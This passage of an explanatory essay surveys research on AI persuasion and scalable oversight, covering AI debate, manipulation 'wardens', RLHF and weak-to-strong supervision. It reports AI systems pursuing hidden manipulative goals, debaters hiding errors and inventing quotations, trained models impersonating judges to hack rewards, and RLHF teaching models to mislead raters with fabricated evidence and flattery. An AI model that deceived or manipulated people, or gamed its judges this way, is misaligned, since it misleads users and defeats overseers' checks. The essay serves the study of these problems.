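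If you are right in 70 out of 100 arguments, an opponent who wins 99% of the time whether you are right or wrong would beat you, on average, in 69.3 of the arguments where you are right and 29.7 of those where you are wrong. You would have been right in 70% of your losses, so you should be exactly as confident after losing as you were before.

| Opponent wins if you are right | Opponent wins if you are wrong | Your confidence after losing | Your confidence after winning |
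|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 28% | 84% |
| 60% | 90% | 61% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% | 68% | 96% |
| 99% | 99% | 70% | 70% |

Losing a debate to a poor debater is stronger evidence of being wrong than losing to a skilled one, because a poor debater needs the facts on their side to win. If GOLEM's Socratic questioning would have beaten the scholars whatever the truth was, their loss gave them little reason to change their minds.

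Three independent losses to the opponent in the second row would bring you down to 41%, but if the opponent uses the same arguments each time, the later losses add little evidence beyond the first.

The persuasion studies can't show which row describes today's AI, because policy questions have no agreed answers to check against. Their closest evidence points towards the lower rows, since accurate and inaccurate individual claims had about the same association with persuasion in the 2026 experiments. On a factual question, the side that is right may still find it easier to produce good evidence, so losing the debate would be a somewhat better sign that the loser is wrong.

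### Refusing to be moved

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (Alexander, 2019) defends ignoring arguments one can't answer. A friend had complained that people lack the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument. Alexander agreed at first, but later decided that doing so would be a terrible idea. He thought he could out-argue a less educated person on most subjects whether or not he was right, and that people who knew more than he did about a field could do the same to him.

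Alexander's example is ancient history. He doesn't want to spend thirty years learning about the Near East, so he believes archaeology professors over books about Venus being a comet. If someone insists on giving him a good argument that historians are wrong about the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind. He calls this "the correct Bayesian action", and it is correct in the last row of the table, because if false arguments convince him as often as true ones do, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true.

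In the other rows, refusing to change one's estimate is a mistake, though a small one against an opponent who wins 60% or 90% of the time. Against the bad debater in the first row, it would leave someone at 70% when they should be at 28%. The policy therefore suits arguments with skilled opponents about unfamiliar subjects, which is roughly how Alexander uses it.

Ignoring arguments also works only if there is someone more reliable to believe. Alexander relies on professors, which is sensible while they are the most reliable source available. If an AI system became more reliable than any professor, a person who ignored its arguments and followed the professors would be wrong more often.

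### Deferring to a known superior

People can learn from such a system without judging its arguments. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga proposes deciding how much weight to give an adviser's opinion by asking, before hearing it, how likely you would be to be right if the two of you disagreed.

Suppose you are right about 70% of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind, a system is right about 90%, and its mistakes are independent of yours. You will be right and the system wrong 7% of the time, and the reverse will happen 27% of the time. When you disagree, you are right in 7 cases out of 34, or 21%. Learning that the system disagrees should lower your confidence from 70% to 21% before you hear its arguments. If it would win the argument 99% of the time whether or not it is right, losing to it should leave your confidence at 21%.

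Elga adds that when an adviser lacks some of your evidence, you should defer to what the adviser would think if they had it. For example, a diagnostic system may lack what a doctor sees at the bedside.

Linda Zagzebski goes further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), arguing that if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working it out yourself, the authority's belief should replace your own reasons rather than being added to them. Applied to AI, this view is the AI preemptionism that Lange rejects.

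Elga and Zagzebski both assume that the adviser says what it believes. In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose which side the models argued, so that assumption doesn't hold. A system that is right 90% of the time when asked for its best judgement may argue just as well for the opposite conclusion if a company or campaign tells it to, and its record is then no reason to believe it. Users often can't see a chatbot's instructions, so they may not know whether they are getting its best answer or a case someone told it to make.

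People who refuse to be moved by arguments they can't answer can keep false beliefs that they would otherwise have come to doubt. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then replied to that evidence in a short written conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

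But Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. In the 2024 study, the researchers had assigned the AI the side that the evidence supported. A person arguing with an AI may not be able to tell whether it is correcting a false belief or creating one. They can judge this better if they find out who chose the AI's side and how reliable its answers are when nobody assigns it one.

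### Slowing down and checking a sample

The 2026 experiments suggest that AI would be less persuasive if it had to write less and more slowly. Even with those limits, it moved people almost ten points, about as much as a coached debater did. Knowing the subject helped people resist a little, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed listeners and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

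Nearly all these experiments took place in writing, yet the participants couldn't tell true claims from false ones. Writing should help people who stop to reread a claim and look it up, whereas an audience in a hall has to rely on memory.

Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take more than an hour, which isn't practical, but checking a few at random can be enough to find out whether the source is careless. If 30% of the claims are false, five random checks have about an 83% chance of finding at least one false claim. The listener has to choose which claims to check, preferably after the conversation, because the AI could pick the ones it was sure of.

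Checking individual claims can't prove whether a conclusion is true, since people often use bad evidence for true conclusions, and a persuader can mislead people with correct claims by choosing which facts to mention. A listener can test for this kind of selection by starting a new conversation and asking the same system to argue the other side. If both cases are equally convincing, the strength of either one is no evidence that its conclusion is true. The Jakarta Post reported that Ranit Aharonov, who managed Project Debater, thought its ability to argue both sides would help people make better decisions. In the debate protocol, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge and answer each other.

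### A second AI as adviser

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second AI could protect people from manipulation. They had 120 people make decisions after talking to Gemini 3 Flash. In some conversations it had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker of two candidates or choose an investment fund with high fees. In others it simply helped. Half the conditions included a "warden", the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the conversation and could send the person private warnings but couldn't block anything.

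These decisions had better and worse options, so the experiment could show when people had made a mistake. People did what the hidden goal required 65.4% of the time without a warden, though some might have done so anyway, and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for a request for access to personal files, and 38 for a choice of business strategy. In the hiring task, it was 19 points and not statistically significant.

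The warnings often included something people could check. One was that a participant should stick to their own calculation of each fund's expected return. Another was that building a website didn't require access to every file in the home directory, which the participant could see was true without trusting the warden.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which a weaker AI played the person. The AI with the hidden goal succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than its target, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. In a smaller comparison, wardens that explained their warnings cut the success rate by 23 percentage points more than wardens that only flagged a risk. The simulated targets followed the warden much more closely than people did, so these results are better for comparing wardens than for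 predicting people's behaviour.

Wardens also give false alarms. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. It prevented 35 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations but caused 8.6 per 100 honest ones, so it does more good than harm only if more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. With the simulation's figures, the threshold is about two in five.

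That calculation understates the warden's value because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Some people who refused an honest request for access to a folder sent the necessary files instead, whereas handing over a whole home directory could do serious damage. Still, a warden that interrupted every conversation with an honest assistant would probably make many people's decisions worse. A warden would make more sense for large investments or access to private files than for help with a recipe.

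The capability gap in the experiment was also fairly small. The manipulator often used pressure and guilt, which a weaker model can recognise without knowing much about the subject. A far more capable system might persuade people using only carefully chosen true facts, leaving a weak warden little to object to. If the warden objected anyway, the person would face two AI systems that contradicted each other and might be unable to check either, like Goldman's novice with two experts.

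## Two AI systems debating before a human judge

A person who can't check either of two AI systems that contradict each other may still be able to check one small point on which they disagree. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, made this the basis of a method for training AI:

1. Two equally capable systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
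3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.
5. One wins and the other loses, and training adjusts both to win more often.

Once a system has been trained, developers could skip the debate and take its first answer. They would be relying on the system to have learned that honest answers win against an equal opponent.

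Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time. If the beaches or the weather mattered more, one of the debaters should have raised them instead. A debater who drops the passport question and suggests Hawaii concedes the point and loses.

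The method assumes that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Neither side has to lie, since both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds in a given setting.

### A dispute that comes down to one number

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how far debate can narrow a dispute. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, and Bob says there are 25. Alice has to say how many of her 26 are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until they are disputing a single number.

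| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 26 | 15 in 1–49, 11 in 50–99 | 50–99 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 6 in 50–74, 5 in 75–99 | 75–99 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 2 in 75–87, 3 in 88–99 | 88–99 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 in 88–93, 1 in 94–99 | 88–93 |
| 88–93 | 2 | 1 in 88–90, 1 in 91–93 | 91–93 |
| 91–93 | 1 | 91 is prime, none in 92–93 | 91 |

Alice now has to claim that 91 is prime. Bob points out that it is 7 × 13, which the judge can confirm by multiplying. The judge has checked six additions and one multiplication without counting any primes. For a dispute over the number of primes below a trillion, about 40 splits would be enough. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have ended up disputing a true statement about a single number, whichever halves he chose.

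The debate shows that 26 is wrong, but not that 25 is right. To believe 25, the judge has to assume that an equally capable opponent would have exposed it if it were false. Random questions protect the verifier in an interactive proof from a dishonest prover, but the judge of a debate relies on the other debater for protection and can be misled if that debater is too weak.

Cao and Zhao (2025) show in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* that debate can fail badly. They had language models debate exam questions, with one defending the official answer and the other an alternative. Mistral 7B, a small model, won only 10% of its debates against the much stronger DeepSeek V3 even when it defended the official answer.

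### Why a weak judge can settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem in which the judge is a computer program, H. Its running time must be *polynomial*, which means it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q.

If only Alice speaks, and makes one statement x, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?" An example is whether a number has a divisor below 1,000, since Alice can simply name one. Computer scientists call this class of questions NP. If Bob may reply with a statement y, the judge can settle whether there is an x that H accepts whatever y Bob chooses. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every":

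there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) accepts.

If the number of turns can also grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every question in PSPACE. The judge runs H only once, on the debate that took place. In Go, for example, two systems could play out the game from a given position to settle whether Black can force a win, and a novice could count the score.

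The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect practical systems to answer every PSPACE question. They also worry that people may judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no argument that would change the judge's mind.

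The first experiment in "AI safety via debate" used an image classifier as the judge instead of a human. The classifier had been trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when those pixels were chosen at random. In the debates, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but on 74.4% when it didn't have to. This supports making debaters state their answers first. However, the liar couldn't misreport the pixels, which made lying harder than it is in ordinary argument.

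### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could win the argument about primes because he could count the primes in each half and see which of Alice's counts was wrong. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates they ran with human debaters and judges. By 2020 they had found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* and had no solution.

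Jevons' number, 8,616,460,799, can illustrate how a debater may know that a claim is false but be unable to find the flaw in the argument for it. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that the number is prime. A quick test can tell her opponent, Bob, that it isn't, without revealing its factors. Alice argues that it has no divisor from 2 to 50,000 and none from 50,001 to 92,824, its approximate square root. One of these claims must be false, but Bob doesn't know which, and Alice may not know either. If he disputes the lower range, he loses, because the only divisor in either range is 89,681. If Alice kept splitting the disputed range and Bob guessed each time, he would reach that divisor roughly once in 100,000 debates.

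A modern computer would find the divisor easily, and Bob could also show the judge the quick test. With a much larger number, finding a divisor might be impractical, and many questions have no quick test. An honest debater might have good reasons to think an engineering plan will fail but be unable to say which of its thousand steps is wrong.

The judge has no good policy when Alice makes a long argument and Bob can't find a flaw in it. If the judge rules for Alice in such cases, dishonest debaters will win with long arguments. If the judge rules against her, honest debaters with long, sound arguments will lose too. The original proposal allows a debater to argue that a question is too hard to settle, but if judges accept this too readily, debaters can use it to avoid any difficult question.

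### Two theoretical replies

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras looked for debates that an honest side can win with a practical amount of computing, even against a dishonest side with vastly more. Their method requires a step-by-step procedure for answering the question. One AI system, Alice, gives the result of the procedure. The other, Bob, carries it out too and looks for mistakes in her work, and the judge checks the disputed step. The steps can include asking a person for a judgement.

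This assumes that the procedure is short enough for the honest side to carry out in full. The quick test for Jevons' number is short enough, but searching for a divisor of a very large number isn't, so the obfuscated argument about divisors would remain a problem.

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes debate so that the opponent doesn't have to locate the flaw in an argument. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the opponent, called the *estimator*, says how likely each of them is to be true. Suppose an argument needs all of its 1,000 steps, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover can win by showing that the estimates are wrong, but it can't do that if it doesn't know where the flaw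 is either.

However, a sound argument with 1,000 steps could get the same 37%, because the difference between 99.9% and 100% for each step is too small to demonstrate. The protocol therefore assumes that an honest prover can find a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates change slightly. A ten-step argument with the same estimates would get 99%. It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments.

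In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou were the first to train AI agents to play this game from start to finish. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but found that the incentives could still go wrong.

### Debaters who know more

Early experimenters had few AI systems that could outperform people on questions with known answers, so they mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as Irving and colleagues had suggested. In a typical experiment, the debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted.

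The usual comparison was *consultancy*, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says the consultant has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where the person sees only one side.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer questions about such stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters, whose debates helped both people and weaker models, and people were the better judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*,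 Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates, which made the judge about four percentage points more accurate.

Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate often did no better than letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from better checking. Finding evidence is useful when the debaters have read more than the judge, but judging a system that reasons better than the judge is a different problem.

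### People judging Claude against itself

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological subjects. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported research. In each debate, one copy defended the true statement and the other the false one, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

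Judges said which statement they believed before and after the debate. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to start with a mistaken belief about the general subject. In the basic experiment, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates. With a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop small enough to be chance, but the judges became more confident.

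In the debate group, 38 of 92 people answered correctly before the debate and 53 did afterwards. That rise, from 41.3% to 57.6%, is statistically significant, but a group this small could plausibly score 57.6% by guessing between two statements. Some of the improvement may also have come from guessing, because if the debate had left everyone so confused that they picked at random, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The consultancy group started near 50%, so guessing wouldn't have improved its score. The experiment is fairly good evidence that debate corrected more beliefs than it made wrong, but it doesn't show that the judges became reliable.

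The judges' confidence was more informative. In the debate and group-discussion experiments combined, judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, and their verdicts made up 28% of the total. A supervisor could act on the confident verdicts and look for other evidence about the rest.

AI judges gave mixed results, as the table shows for three of the eight models tested without any instruction about what to believe.

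| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, whereas people could learn them from the debaters. If so, the human result may reflect Claude's value as a source of facts more than debate's power to expose a clever falsehood. The researchers also wrote the answer key, and no specialists verified it.

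### Rhetoric and speaking order

In the persuasion experiments, nobody argued against the AI. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent makes people harder to manipulate. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit in a detective story and another accused an innocent suspect. The 369 judges hadn't read the story. Both debaters had to stick to the story's facts, but in most debates one side used a manipulative style.

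The four styles were repeating or building on an early impression, arguing at greater length, using logical fallacies, and adding impressive jargon. Together they moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for each style ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but each was based on too few judges to be conclusive. Only 30% of participants identified the manipulative side, and they were less likely to vote for it than the others were (48% against 63%).

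Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Some of this gap may come from the stories, because there were only four and each always had the same speaking order. Averaged over both orders, judges were right only about half the time, so telling the truth helped a side less than rhetoric did. But these were hard cases, because the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom readers suspected most.

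The manipulation may also have been stronger than usual, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way. Training could select for the same thing, though, since a system rewarded for winning will repeat whatever sways its judge. The study doesn't show whether models would learn the manipulative styles through training, because the researchers told them to use those styles.

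Neither experiment required the debaters to narrow their dispute to one checkable fact, as Alice and Bob did with 91. Judges had to weigh everything both sides had said, so rhetoric had more opportunity to sway them. Among the judges in Liu and colleagues' study who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may simply have been more careful readers, but it would be easy to test whether instructing judges to look for such evidence helps.

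### When a jury helps

If one judge is right 57.6% of the time, a majority of three independent judges would be right about 61% of the time, and a majority of 115 about 95%. Carro and colleagues found a similar improvement with small groups of people. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

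The calculation for 115 judges assumes that each has the same chance of being right on every question. But an average of 57.6% could include some questions that nearly everyone gets right and others that most people get wrong. If only 40% of people choose the right answer to a question, a majority of 115 judges will choose it less than 2% of the time. A debater who knows which mistakes people share would try to steer the debate towards them.

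In a 2026 paper on "judge hacking", Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues showed that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors. They suggested using diverse juries, since judges with different weaknesses are harder to fool all at once.

Carro and colleagues' AI juries offer some support for this. In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer during discussion (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). In mixed juries of seven, minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed juries differed in both model and assigned personality, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped.

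### A critic has to know more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a computer could check. One model proposed a solution, and a second copy of the model acted as critic and agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In their form of consultancy, the proposer defended the answer it had chosen, so neither arrangement forced a model to lie.

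The table shows how many problems each model could solve alone. The last column gives debate's advantage over consultancy, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
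| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The gap in solving ability doesn't explain where debate helped. Two of the pairs working on code had almost the same gap, but only one gained. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. With gpt-oss, the critic was no better than the judge at this. Adding the critic also made the judge less careful. The judge had done its own checking in 82% of correct verdicts with consultancy, but in 31% with debate.

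When debate helped, it did so mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further exchanges made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and concluded that the judge needs a minimum level of ability.

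Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one in eight logic puzzles, but it could still use a critic's objection, because checking a specific inconsistency in a grid is much easier than finding the pattern. The original debate proposal relies on this difference in difficulty.

### Training on debates

A system trained to satisfy a judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, a problem called *reward hacking*. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an opponent could prevent this. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

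Without an opponent, the model (Alice) got better at mathematics for a while and then worse, even though the judge kept giving it higher scores. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60%, almost always. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

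In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, Bob, who gained whatever score Alice lost. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain was small, but accuracy also stayed close to its peak instead of falling. This helps developers who have no answer key, because they wouldn't know when to stop training.

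One version of Bob's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge, but Bob learned to attack correct solutions anyway because only attacks earned a reward. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They think debate training probably teaches debaters to exploit the judge by default.

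When the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. When they then allowed Alice a rebuttal, the judge regained most of the lost accuracy.

In a separate test, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when his reward depended on the answer key. But he improved only slowly when it depended on convincing a weak judge of the truth.

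Training can work even when the judge's verdicts are poor. Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections, yet Alice's answers still improved. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Training still rewards Alice for being right, because her right answers are accepted more often. But if 70% of her answers are right, about two-thirds of the answers the judge rejects will also be right. A developer could therefore use such a judge to train a model, but a user shouldn't rely on the judge's verdicts.

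### How far the debaters exceeded their judges

Flash Lite could solve about 67% of the mathematics problems by itself. The model it judged started slightly below that and ended about eight points above it. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, debaters solved 8.5 to 50 percentage points more of the problems than their judges did. Carro and colleagues chose a debater, Claude, that does better than their AI judges on standard benchmarks, but they didn't measure the gap between Claude and people on the statements it debated. Liu and colleagues' debaters had an advantage mainly because they had access to the story and the judges didn't.

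None of these studies showed that its debaters were superhuman at the task. Kenton and colleagues point out that a judge one step below the debaters may be a realistic model of a company that uses last year's AI to train this year's. Results from such a judge are much weaker evidence about people judging systems far beyond any expert. In the Elo-gap study in the next section, debate became less successful as the debaters' advantage grew.

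The experiments also do little to test whether an honest debater can find the error in an obfuscated argument. In Elasky and colleagues' successful cases, the critic could often tell that a solution was wrong and point to a specific inconsistency. The task is harder when the honest side is right but can't locate the error, and its opponent has learned to hide errors from people.

Researchers could use computer-checked mathematics to test debates in which both systems are far more capable than any of the judges. They could take intermediate claims from a proof too long for anyone to read, reverse half of them so that they are false, and have two systems debate each one before mathematicians who can't see the proof. The researchers would know the correct answers from the proof checker. Good results would not show that people can judge such debates about medicine or policy, where fewer disputes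 come down to something as easy to check as 7 × 13.

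## Training a stronger model with weaker judges

Someone who misjudges a debate has made one mistake. When a company trains a model on people's judgements, a mistake that many raters share can become part of how the model behaves. The usual method for training chatbots in this way is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People rate a sample of the model's answers, often by choosing the better of two.
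2. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those ratings.
3. The developers train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Developers use a reward model because the third step needs far more ratings than people could supply. The developers want correct answers, but raters approve answers that look correct in the time they have to check, and the reward model learns to predict that approval.

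Suppose a model can't answer a question, and raters accept 40% of its plain wrong answers but 70% of its wrong answers that include an invented quotation. Training on these ratings will favour inventing quotations, even though nobody wanted that and the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Training on ratings works much better when raters can easily spot a wrong answer, because the model then has to be right to earn a good score.

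### Raters who got worse

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this effect systematically, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models with a standard form of RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. The raters didn't know which version had written an answer.

In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements.

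The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. They didn't have enough human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests.

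| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' errors before and after | Wrong answers accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved more answers after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the first row, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance.

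The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented statistics more convincing. The programming model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote before training, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of a student's tests. They were also harder to read, so students relied even more on testing.

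The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they weren't being lazy. The training method wasn't at fault either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that arises by accident.

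None of these models was superhuman. People without a time limit had written the answer key for the reading task, so these raters could probably have found many of the mistakes with more time. The experiment shows what happens when judges have too little time to check. Judges of a superhuman system could be unable to check its answers adequately however much time they had.

Later evidence supports this. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A similar failure occurred in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, where an AI judge kept raising its scores after the mathematics of the model being trained had started to get worse.

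Elasky and colleagues add that accepting a bad answer does more harm in training than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. RLHF made the raters more likely to accept bad answers.

### What public votes reward

Chatbot Arena also ranks models. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. Unlike a chess result, which is decided by the rules, a vote shows only which answer someone preferred. Wen and colleagues point out that the voters are anonymous and untrained, and often spend about a minute on a comparison.

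In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had optimised for conversation. It came second in the ranking, while the version Meta released came 32nd. The site's operators published examples of the votes and said style and tone had been an important factor. Many of the winning answers were long, chatty and full of emojis.

The operators can adjust for some of this. They estimate how much a model's chance of winning rises with longer answers and extra formatting, then calculate what its rating would be without that advantage. This correction is sensible, but it may penalise a model whose answers are longer because they are more useful. It also can't remove the effect of anything the operators don't measure, such as flattery.

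Experiments in 2026 suggest that style still affects how people judge AI. Manipulative styles swayed the judges in Liu and colleagues' debates, and Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasive AI lost its lead when it had to write briefly and slowly. Neither study tested a public ranking, but people who vote in one have less reason to be careful than paid judges.

Votes are still useful for finding out which chatbot people like using, but they are weaker evidence of which one is right, especially on questions the voters couldn't have answered themselves. Training a model to win votes weakens that evidence further, because the model can then rise in the ranking without becoming more capable.

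### Imitating a superhuman system

To study whether people can supervise a superhuman system, researchers need a way to tell whether the supervision worked. They can imitate the problem with a system that is more capable than its supervisors but less capable than someone who can check the result.

Ajeya Cotra proposed one such test, called *sandwiching*, in 2021. For example, people with no medical training could try to get reliable medical advice from a model that knows more medicine than they do. Doctors would not help them and would assess the advice only at the end. The model is "sandwiched" between the untrained people and the doctors.

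Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in 2022. People answered difficult exam questions and questions about long stories with help from an unreliable chatbot. These people did better than the chatbot alone and better than people working without it. This shows that people can get useful information from a system they can't fully trust. However, the chatbot wasn't trying to mislead them, and nobody trained it on their judgements.

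*Weak-to-strong generalisation* replaces human supervisors with a small AI model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They trained a much larger model on those labels. To see how well the large model could do, they trained another copy of it on correct labels and called that copy's performance the ceiling.

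They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(trained − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 85%, then the large model has gained 15 of a possible 25 points, and the performance gap recovered is 0.6. A score of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

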